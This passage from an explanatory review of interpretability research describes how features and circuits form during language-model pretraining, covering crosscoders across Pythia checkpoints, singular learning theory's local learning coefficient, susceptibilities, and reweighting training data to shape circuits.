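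However, some features took on unrelated meanings during training while keeping the same number. Xu and colleagues consider strict tracking of the initial features impractical and describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying general dynamics.

### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on all the checkpoints at once, so its features don't have to be matched between checkpoints. Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024 to compare layers and models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) applied them to checkpoints of two Pythia models.

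They run the same text through every checkpoint. For a given token, let x_c be the activation vector at checkpoint c. The crosscoder computes

a = σ(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c a + b_c

Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix E_c, and the crosscoder adds up their outputs. The activation function σ then sets most entries to zero, giving one list of feature activations, a, shared by all the checkpoints. Each checkpoint has its own decoder matrix D_c, which turns the shared activations into an estimate of that checkpoint's vector. b and b_c are constant offsets. Feature i therefore has a single activation on each token but a different decoder vector, d_ci, at each checkpoint.

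Training minimises

loss = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i Ω(a_i · ‖d_ci‖)

where Ω is a penalty based on the tanh function, with an extra charge for features that are active very often.

The length of the decoder vector, ‖d_ci‖, is the feature's decoder norm, which measures its strength at checkpoint c. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on some text, but the model at step 0 does not represent that feature. A decoder norm of 0.5 at step 0 would add an unwanted vector of length 2 to the reconstruction. If the reconstruction was otherwise exact, this would add 4 to the squared error and also increase the sparsity penalty. Training can avoid both increases by shrinking the norm towards zero. At a later checkpoint where the model does represent the feature, the vector reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so the norm stays large. Plotting the norm against the training step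 shows how the feature's strength changes during training.

Ge and colleagues count a feature as active at a checkpoint only if its input multiplied by its decoder norm at that checkpoint exceeds a threshold. This prevents features from becoming permanently inactive at some checkpoints, but in practice it leaves absent features with small positive decoder norms.

### What formed when in Pythia

Ge and colleagues studied the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using crosscoders with up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. Although the crosscoders share activations across checkpoints, they reconstructed each checkpoint about as well as separate dictionaries did.

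Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features existed before training. Their norms dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually declined. These features mostly respond to single tokens, which even a random network can distinguish because each token has its own embedding. Emergent features began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, or less than 1 per cent of training. Some appeared abruptly and others grew slowly.

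Most emergent features lasted once they had formed, with norms above 0.3 of their maximum at more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so these features were present at nearly all the checkpoints available to them.

The directions of most features also changed drastically around step 1,000, becoming nearly orthogonal (perpendicular) to their earlier directions. Afterwards they rotated more slowly and stayed noticeably similar to their final directions. Some of the change around step 1,000 may be features acquiring a direction for the first time rather than existing features reorganising. The measurement covers emergent features, most of which were very weak before that step, and a decoder vector with almost no length may have no meaningful direction. Two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions would also be nearly orthogonal.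 The speed of the change is unknown because there is no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000.

The model's loss falls fastest in the first few hundred steps, when few new features form. Ge and colleagues found that during this period the model mostly learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow each other. The loss approached the lowest value that these statistics alone allow.

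They also estimated how much of the activation space the features occupy. The share belonging to feature i is

dimensionality_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (d̂_i · d_j)²

where d̂_i is d_i scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature that overlaps with no others has a dimensionality of 1, while two identical features have ½ each. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70 per cent of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model compresses its initial features to make room for new ones. They call the two periods a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase.

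Within the second phase, simpler features tended to come first. Using fixed rules, the researchers identified three kinds in Pythia-6.9B:

| Kind of feature | Number found | When most of them formed |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token: responds to whatever follows a particular token | 230 | Steps 1,000–5,000 |
| Induction: responds when a pair of tokens is about to repeat | 827 | Steps 10,000–100,000 |
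| Context-sensitive: active throughout text of a particular kind | 822 | Steps 10,000–100,000 |

This order fits the two steps of the induction circuit. But the induction heads in the previous section appeared by roughly step 3,000, and most of these induction features formed later. The two findings are compatible if a few heads learn to copy early and the model keeps developing features for particular kinds of repetition.

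More complex features tended to peak later in training, but the link was weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 random emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme), based on the text that activated them most. The ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with the training step at which a feature's norm peaked. This is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), but peak time accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in the ratings. A feature can also peak long after it first appears, so the correlation is weak evidence about the order in which features emerge.

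### From features to behaviour

To find out which features affect what the model can do, Ge and colleagues calculated an attribution score for every feature at every checkpoint. They used three kinds of task with Pythia-160M: subject–verb agreement, induction and indirect object identification. For agreement, they compared a sentence with a version in which the noun's number was changed, such as "The teachers near the desk" and "The teacher near the desk". The score is

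attribution_i = (a_i − ã_i) · ∂m/∂a_i

where a_i and ã_i are the feature's activations on the original and changed sentences. The measure m is the model's preference for the right verb form, and the last factor is how much m changes per unit of activation. If a plural feature's activation falls from 5 to 1 when the noun becomes singular, and each unit adds 0.2 to the preference for "are", its attribution is (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.8. (These numbers are invented.)

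The model isn't linear, so this rate can change between the two sentences. The researchers therefore averaged it over ten evenly spaced points between the two sets of activations, a method called integrated gradients. The induction task has no natural changed version, so for that task they compared each activation with zero and measured the log-probability of the correct token.

When a phrase separates the subject from its verb, as in "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns became important first. Features for the intervening phrase and its end came later, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different points in training. This resembles the attention heads that replace each other while a circuit's algorithm stays the same. But two of the three features have almost the same description, so the crosscoder may have split a single feature into two, each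 covering a different period of training.

Ge and colleagues then tested the rankings with two ablations on 1,000 examples of each task. They removed the highest-scoring features to test whether those features were necessary, then removed all the others to test whether the highest-scoring ones were sufficient. For subject–verb agreement and induction, removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt performance at checkpoints throughout training, and keeping only a few tens was enough to largely recover it.

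For indirect object identification, removing the top features greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those features didn't restore it. Ge and colleagues think the features that distinguish the two names are only part of what the task requires. Their general conclusion that the method finds necessary and sufficient components therefore doesn't hold for this task.

The ablations show that the model at a given checkpoint depends on certain features, but not that the model improved because those features formed. Testing this causal claim would require changing the training, as Olsson and colleagues did for induction heads.

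### Features that matter at one checkpoint

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, judge when a feature matters by its effect on a task rather than by its decoder norms. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B. They chose checkpoints around large changes in the model's accuracy at subject–verb agreement or in its middle-layer activations.

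A feature's indirect effect (IE) is how much the model's preference for the correct verb falls when the feature's activation is set to zero. Bayazit and colleagues estimate it with integrated gradients. For checkpoint c, the Relative Indirect Effect is

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|

where the sum covers all the checkpoints in the crosscoder. If removing a feature has effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 at three checkpoints, its scores are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Effects of 2, 6 and 2 would give the same scores, so RelIE shows when a feature mattered most but not how much it mattered.

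These are some of the results for Pythia 1B, at checkpoints with 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training:

| What the feature responds to | RelIE at 1B | RelIE at 4B | RelIE at 286B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
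| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early model relied more on particular words and endings, and the later one on broader grammatical categories. People described the features without seeing the scores, which makes it less likely that they read this trend into the features. Accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, but the features the model relied on continued to change.

Early in BLOOM's training, features were often specific to one language, such as a feature for the main verb in English sentences. By the end of training, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their ten most important agreement features. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of the features Hindi shared with the other languages responded to punctuation. Bayazit and colleagues describe the overall change as single-language features merging into multilingual ones. The scores are consistent with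 a merger, but they would look the same if the model built new multilingual features and stopped using the old ones.

RelIE can exaggerate how specific a feature is to one checkpoint. The researchers set effects below 0.1 to zero, so effects of 0.11 and 0.09 at two checkpoints become scores of 1 and 0. Taking absolute values also hides whether a feature helps or hurts, so a feature that helped early and did equal damage later would look equally useful at both checkpoints.

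The crosscoder's accuracy also varies between checkpoints. Replacing the Pythia layer's output with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The crosscoder is therefore least accurate at the final checkpoint, where the claims about abstract features matter most.

Bayazit and colleagues also compared RelIE with decoder norms. They removed important features one at a time and measured how much more this hurt one checkpoint than another. In Pythia, the result had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with RelIE and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm. In OLMo, the figures were 0.952 and 0.843. RelIE had an advantage because it estimates almost the same quantity that the test measures. The norm does fairly well for a measure that doesn't depend on the task, but its correlation was only 0.316 on one type of sentence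 for Pythia's two earliest checkpoints.

### Does a vanished norm mean the feature is gone?

Ge and colleagues checked their use of decoder norms by training a linear classifier at each checkpoint to predict from the model's activations whether a given crosscoder feature was active. The classifier should do badly if the model doesn't represent the feature at that checkpoint. Its error had an average correlation of −0.867 with the decoder norm, so a larger norm usually means the feature is easier to read from the model's activations.

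This supports the norm as a general guide, but the norm can vanish in at least two ways while the information remains. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified both when comparing the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version. Earlier work had treated a feature with no decoder norm in the base model as added by chat training.

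They call the first problem complete shrinkage. An L1 penalty is proportional to a feature's activation multiplied by its decoder norm, so it can remove a weak contribution altogether. Suppose a feature really contributes s to the base model's activations, and the crosscoder reconstructs this as y. Training minimises

(s − y)² + λy

for which the best value is y = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, the crosscoder reconstructs a contribution of 3 as 2 and a contribution of 0.8 as nothing. The feature's norm is then zero in the base model, and its contribution ends up in the reconstruction error.

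The second problem is latent decoupling, in which other features reconstruct a shared concept in one of the models. The L1 penalty doesn't prevent this. A shared feature with an activation of 2 and a norm of 1 in each model has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two features with the same activation and norm, one for each model, have a total penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The same concept can therefore appear as one feature that persists or as two that seem unrelated.

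To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the value of β that minimises Σ ‖β · a · d_chat − x_base‖²

They do the same for the chat model and divide β_base by β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Repeating the test separately on the reconstruction and on its error shows which of the two problems occurred. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the test.

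A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text and doesn't penalise the norms directly. With this rule, the selected features were split in half by how chat-specific they looked. Adding the more chat-specific half to the base model's activations closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions early in a response, while adding the other half closed 6 per cent. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by norm didn't pick out the ones that mattered.

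Bayazit and colleagues use the L1 penalty for their checkpoints. Ge and colleagues use a tanh penalty, which is almost identical to L1 for weak features, so it could also shrink a feature that is only starting to form. A feature's norm may therefore begin to rise only after the model has started representing the feature. Applying the test by Minder and colleagues at each checkpoint would measure this delay.

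Ge and colleagues found a clear case of one concept split across several features. In Pythia-160M, three features responded to long stretches of repeated text, each during a different part of training. Anyone tracking just one of them would see the model suddenly acquire the feature and later lose it, but almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one such feature. Larger dictionaries split the concept more finely, from three features in a dictionary of 6,144 to eight in one of 98,304. The researchers consider such splitting rare and found it mainly among features that are active very often. But the classifier check used the smallest dictionary, which split concepts the least, whereas many of the main results come from the largest.

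### What shared activations and single layers leave out

A crosscoder gives each feature one activation for all checkpoints, so it assumes that what activates the feature stays the same. The narrowing of "firm" breaks this assumption. A crosscoder would have to represent it with one feature that covers all uses of the word, whose norm falls, and another for companies, whose norm rises, as if one feature had disappeared and another had emerged. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different circumstances. SAE-Track follows the same change as a single feature becoming narrower, but it can also keep the same number for a feature whose meaning has changed completely.

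A crosscoder's activations combine information from every checkpoint, so researchers can train it only after they have all the checkpoints they want to compare. This means it can't give an early warning during the run, whereas SAE-Track can follow a model while it trains.

Crosscoder features also depend on the random seed. Within one crosscoder, a feature's identity is fixed across checkpoints, but a crosscoder trained with another seed could divide the same activations into features with different histories. Training several would show which histories recur. For unstable features, the results of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest following the region of activation space that the features span together instead of each feature separately.

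The main experiments also cover only one layer at a time. Ge and colleagues trained further crosscoders for all 12 layers of Pythia-160M and found similar patterns in most of the middle layers. In the first two layers, most features were present from initialisation. But these crosscoders have separate dictionaries, which don't link features in one layer to features in the next. If a feature disappears from layer 6, the model may have stopped computing it or may now compute it in layer 7. A similar shift occurred in Pythia-160M when one attention head lost its function and a head in a later layer took it over.

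For the same reason, a feature's history doesn't show what produces the feature. A plural-subject feature in layer 6 could keep the same norm while the heads that supply its input change completely. To detect this, researchers would need to follow the connections between features as well as the features themselves. Bayazit and colleagues propose this extension to circuits as future work. It would take a lot of memory and compute, since a crosscoder's requirements already grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, and each additional layer would add more.

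## How internal structure responds to the training data

Checkpoints can show when a head or feature formed, but not which training data it depends on. Researchers could find out by retraining the model many times, leaving out a different kind of text each time. Researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, instead try to estimate this from a single trained model. They make many small random changes to its weights and record how the loss on different pieces of text changes.

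The approach builds on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different parameter settings can give the same predictions. Neural networks are such models. For example, if a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, only the product matters, so u = 2 and v = 3 give the same output as u = 1 and v = 6. The theory relates what a model has learned to how freely its parameters can vary without raising the loss.

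### Measuring how tightly the data constrain a model

Lau and colleagues introduced the local learning coefficient in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings near the trained model whose loss is within ε of its own. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c and m are constants and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ.

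Suppose a model has one parameter w and its loss is w². The settings with a loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^½, so λ = ½. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near zero, the length is 2ε^¼ and λ = ¼. If the loss doesn't depend on w, the length never shrinks and λ = 0. With two parameters and a loss of (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so λ is ½, as if there were only one parameter.

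The coefficient therefore counts the directions that the data constrain, giving less weight to flatter ones. As Barez and colleagues explain, a high value means that small changes to the parameters are more likely to raise the loss substantially. Models with similar training losses can have different coefficients.

Measuring this volume directly is impossible in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers instead draw samples near the trained parameters w* with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient descent. The sampler aims to visit each setting w with a probability proportional to

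exp(−nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²)

Here L is the loss, nβ determines how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and γ determines how strongly it stays near w*. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) recommends a γ that lets the samples cover the region around w* without reaching neighbouring minima. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

If nβ is 30 and the samples have an average loss 0.5 higher than the trained model's, the estimate is 15. (These numbers are invented.)

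Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate during the training of small transformers, including a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and no MLP layers. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, and found that the stages matched changes in what the model could do. The language model first learned which pairs of tokens are common, then longer phrases, and then formed the induction circuit. Because the estimate is a single number for the whole model, researchers can't use it to tell which part of the model changed.

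*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) therefore introduced refined versions of the coefficient. One version varies the weights of a single attention head and freezes all other weights, and another measures the loss on a chosen kind of text. In the same small model, the coefficients of different heads diverged as training continued. This helped the researchers find a previously unidentified circuit for multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "neither … nor". Removing six heads in the second layer mainly harmed predictions of these sequences.

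### Susceptibility

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, asked how a head's coefficient would change if the training data changed slightly, for example by including a little more computer code. They call this response a susceptibility. It can be defined for a single token y in a context x:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

For each sample, φ is how much the average loss rises when only the head's weights change, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token, and L is the average loss on all the text. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

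The formula predicts how changing the data would affect the average φ, without the need to retrain the model. If the chosen token became more common, weight settings that predict it badly would become less likely under the sampling distribution. If those settings also tend to have a high φ, the average φ would fall, which is why the formula has a minus sign.

Here is an invented example with four samples and three tokens:

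| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| ℓ − L for token A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −0.05 |
| ℓ − L for token B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| ℓ − L for token C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The average of φ is 0.2 and the average for token A is 1.5. In every sample, the two values differ from their averages by 0.1 and 0.5 in the same direction, so the product of the two differences is 0.05. The covariance is therefore 0.05 and the susceptibility is −0.05.

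Changes that damage the head also make token A harder to predict, which suggests that the head helps to predict A. Baker and colleagues call this expression. The same changes make token B easier to predict, which suggests that the head normally makes B harder to predict. They call this suppression. They first subtract the head's average over all tokens, so expression and suppression are relative to that average.

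Susceptibility measures something different from ablation and from the effectiveness of a single weight, which both concern removing part of the model at one checkpoint. For the heads and datasets that Baker and colleagues compared, a token's susceptibility barely correlated with the change in its loss when they removed the head. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information, but it also means that ablation doesn't confirm their reading of expression and suppression for individual tokens.

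### Separating induction heads from multigram heads

Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for all 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter model on 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, court opinions and scientific papers. This gave a response matrix for each layer, with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of columns that account for most of the variation between rows.

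The first component accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. All the heads contributed to it about equally, and it mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings.

The second component accounted for only 1.8 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 0.4 per cent in the second, but it separated the heads by function. The two induction heads and the three first-layer heads that supply them with information were on one side, and the remaining heads, including all six multigram heads, were on the other. The heads in the induction circuit expressed repeated phrases and suppressed word endings, while the other heads did the opposite.

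The researchers knew from earlier work which heads belonged to the induction circuit, but they didn't use that information in the calculation. The same separation appeared in all four training runs they examined, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Still, someone who didn't already know which heads were in the circuit would have had to guess that such a small component was important. A third component partly matched, though less clearly, the heads that earlier ablations had linked to closing brackets.

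### Tokens that produce similar responses

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of tokens instead of groups of heads. Spectroscopy studies a material through its response to light of different frequencies, and here each token in its context plays the role of the light. The researchers computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and connected each token to those with the most similar susceptibilities. They then searched the resulting graph for groups with low conductance, meaning that few of a group's connections lead outside it.

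They found 510 clusters. Tokens with the same text but different functions often fell into different clusters:

- An asterisk for multiplication was separate from an asterisk for Markdown formatting.
- The opening bracket in "f(x)" was separate from the one in a multiple-choice option such as "(a)".

Conversely, "will", "must", "should" and "would" formed one cluster when they followed a subject, so the responses depend on more than the token itself. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers checked them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90 per cent of their tokens.

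Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by decomposing the data into patterns. A token's susceptibility is the sum of the model's responses to these patterns, weighted by how strongly each pattern accounts for the token. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. Researchers can't observe the patterns directly, so the link between a cluster and a particular pattern remains a hypothesis.

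Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) matched a sparse autoencoder feature. The features came from the larger Pythia-70M because none were available for the 14-million-parameter model. A matching feature had to be unusually active on the cluster's tokens, so a match shows that the two methods group text in similar ways, but not that they found the same mechanism. A token can also activate several features but belongs to at most one cluster.

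The clusters also remained coherent when the researchers recalculated the responses in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched for new clusters in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. Larger models presumably respond to more patterns, so the method seems to miss many of them. Gordon and colleagues suggest that noisier sampling and the larger number of dimensions may be partly responsible.

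### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse the calculation. If dh lists small changes in how much of each kind of text the training data contains, and the matrix χ contains the susceptibilities, the predicted change in the model's internal measurements is

dμ = χ · dh

leaving out a constant factor. To produce a chosen change dμ, they calculate

dh = χ⁺ · dμ

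where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. This gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the chosen result, if such a change exists. Suppose one measurement has susceptibilities of 3 and 4 to two kinds of text, and the aim is to raise it by 1. The solution is to increase the two kinds of text by 3/25 = 0.12 and 4/25 = 0.16, because 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. (These numbers are invented.)

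Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction circuit of the 3-million-parameter model. The second principal component links that circuit to repeated phrases, so applying the calculation means changing how much those phrases count in training. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new models with each multiplier.

Induction heads almost completely failed to form with a weight of 0. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and followed the induction pattern more strongly. Models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, while those with the normal weight usually had one. Every altered setting raised the loss on the original data, and a weight of 0 also affected the heads' responses to numbers and parts of words.

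The experiment shows that the circuit depends on repeated phrases in the training data, but it is a weak test of the method for choosing data. Anyone who knows that induction heads complete repeated phrases could have chosen similar tokens by hand.

### Two algorithms that fit the same data

The result of the second experiment is harder to predict. Small transformers had to decide whether a sequence of parentheses was correctly nested, as in "(())()". The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. Testing a model on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

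Singular learning theory predicts which of two solutions with equal loss is more probable after training on n examples. If λ_A and λ_B are their local learning coefficients, then, leaving out smaller terms,

odds of A over B ≈ n^(λ_B − λ_A)

With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5 in A's favour, the odds are 100 to 1. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's. They found two types and generated more of each. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. In "almost equal" sequences, the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by two, and closing parentheses tend to come too early.

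They then trained 100 models on each dataset:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 0 means the models compare counts, and an accuracy near 1 means they check nesting. Both datasets moved the results in the intended direction, although the two rules give the same answer on every added example.

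As planned, the "almost nested" sequences raised the coefficient of models that check nesting and left the others nearly unchanged. The "almost equal" sequences were supposed to raise the coefficient of models that compare counts. Instead, they lowered the coefficients of both kinds of model, with a larger drop for models that check nesting. This still favoured nesting. The researchers suggest that the linear approximation may have failed because the change in the data was too large. They had replaced about a third of the original examples to make this dataset.

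A simpler explanation also fits the results. "Almost nested" sequences look correct until the model compares the counts, so training on them favors counting, while training on "almost equal" sequences favors checking the order because they often break the nesting rule early. The susceptibilities were useful for finding these examples, but the experiment doesn't show that the change in coefficients caused the change in algorithm.

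### What the method can answer, and at what size

Of the three questions about a network, this work mainly addresses why training produced a structure, and it answers only the part that depends on the data. It partly addresses what a head does on all inputs, since it shows which kinds of text the head responds to across a large sample, but not what the head computes. It can't trace how a model reached its answer to one prompt.

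Researchers have tested the parts of the method on models of very different sizes:

| Use | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the coefficient of a whole language model | 6.9 billion parameters | – |
| Measuring susceptibilities for every head | 1.4 billion | About $5,000 per checkpoint |
| Reweighting data to change a known circuit | 3 million | About 500 times the cost of training the model |
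| Calculating new data weights to change benchmark results | 9 billion | About 2,000 hours on a B200 GPU |

The estimates for the 6.9-billion-parameter model come from *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). In the last case, from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet worked with a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot on the scores. Such models often give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. After reweighting, accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on comparisons where the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted. It fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent on those where the better answer was longer or more heavily formatted, and overall accuracy barely changed.

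Accuracy fell most on safe requests that the model should prefer to see answered. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. Restoring the normal weights of these pairs removed about two thirds of the drop. This is a practical way to trace a side effect to particular data. But Wang and colleagues measured losses on a benchmark, not the responses of heads or circuits, so the study doesn't show that researchers can control the internal structure of a model this large.

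The theory also describes a probability distribution over parameter settings, whereas a training run follows one path from random initial weights to one final setting. The hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to find the solutions the distribution favours, and Wang and Murfet acknowledge that it has only some supporting evidence. Their 100 models trained on the original parentheses data didn't all learn the same rule, so the initial weights and the order of the data matter too.

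The sampling itself may be a more serious problem. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested it on Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. With a γ large enough to prevent this, the samples depended only on γ, not on the loss. Estimates made with standard settings may therefore describe a region far from the trained model.

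Ji and colleagues instead kept their samples within a region where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. They compared the results with a circuit for closing brackets they had identified through interventions. At the final checkpoint, the coefficients of the model's 144 heads and MLP layers had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effects of removing those components. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

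Ji and colleagues also examined changes between checkpoints, using an estimate that counts constrained directions, as the coefficient is meant to do. Changes in this count and changes in the effect of removing a component had a correlation of 0.47 for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those in it. They explain that the components in the circuit became more important by strengthening their effects along directions that were already constrained, which doesn't change the count.

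## Combining a feature's history with a traced prompt

An attribution graph for "36+59=" shows the steps a finished model takes, and a feature's history shows when one of the features in those steps formed. Neither shows when the model learned a step. The feature for sums ending in 5 and the feature for sums ending in 95 could both have existed for most of training before the first began to activate the second. To find out when the model learned that step, researchers would have to trace the same prompt at many checkpoints, using features they can recognise at each one.

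No published study seems to have combined a feature's training history with a traced prompt. Searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no transcoder trained across the checkpoints of a pretraining run, and no series of attribution graphs computed across such checkpoints. Ge and colleagues scored each feature's effect on the output at every checkpoint, but only within one layer and without edges between features. Most of the necessary tools exist, though, and related studies suggest where the combination could fail.

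### The procedure

Dating the steps of a trace would take four stages:

1. Trace the prompt in the final model and choose the edges to date.
2. Find the same features at earlier checkpoints.
3. Recompute the edges at each checkpoint, with that checkpoint's own attention patterns and error terms.
4. Change the training data or the training run to test what the step depended on.

Starting from the final trace misses any mechanism that the model used for a while and then dropped. Researchers would therefore also need traces from a few earlier checkpoints, such as the first one where the model gets the sum right.

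At early checkpoints the model won't answer 95, so an ordinary graph, which starts from the most likely next tokens, would start from different tokens at different checkpoints. *Circuit-Diff* compares a model's graphs before and after an edit to its weights, and starts each graph from one chosen token with a weight of 1. A feature's influence is then its share of the attribution to that token. For the sum, every graph could start from "95", even at checkpoints where the model assigns it a low probability.

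For the second stage, researchers could use the final model's dictionary at every checkpoint, retrain it at each checkpoint, or train one dictionary on all the checkpoints together. Using the final model's dictionary preserves what the features mean, but it only works at checkpoints where the model is similar enough to the final one.

The fourth stage is necessary because knowing when a change happened doesn't show what caused it. Suppose the edge into the feature for 95 grows just as the model gets better at sums. Researchers could remove worked sums from the training text at that point, or give them more weight as in patterning, and see whether the edge and the accuracy shift together. They could also hold the ends-in-5 feature at zero for part of the run and see whether the next step takes longer to form. Any disturbance can slow training, so they would have to do the same to unrelated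 features for comparison.

### Why an edge grew

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. At an early checkpoint, the ends-in-5 feature has an activation a of 1 and a connection w of 0.2 to the feature for 95. At the final checkpoint they are 2 and 0.5. The edge has grown from 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 to 2 × 0.5 = 1, a rise of 0.8. Writing Δ for the change between the checkpoints, the rise splits into

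Δ(aw) = w_early · Δa + a_early · Δw + Δa · Δw

The higher activation alone would add 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the stronger connection alone would add 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The remaining 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 exists only because both changed.

An intermediate checkpoint can help assign that last part. If the activation had already reached 2 while the connection was still 0.2, the activation first raised the edge by 0.2, and the connection then raised it by 0.6. If the connection changed first, it raised the edge by 0.3, and the activation then raised it by 0.5. Both histories have the same endpoints, so the endpoints alone can't distinguish them.

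The split also depends on how the dictionary scales its features, because higher activations with shorter decoder vectors can write the same thing. If the dictionary for the final checkpoint happens to use a different scale from the early one, the same rise of 0.8 divides differently:

| Final activation × connection | From activation | From connection | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
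| 4 × 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1 × 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The model is identical in all three rows. Applying the same rescaling at both checkpoints would leave the split unchanged, so the checkpoints only need a common scale. Researchers could set one by giving every feature's decoder vector a length of 1 at each checkpoint, so that the activation measures how much the feature writes. The target needs a common scale too. If one dictionary doubles both the target's encoder vector and its threshold, every edge into the target also doubles, and even the total rise of 0.8 is no longer meaningful. Dividing each edge by the target's threshold would correct for this.

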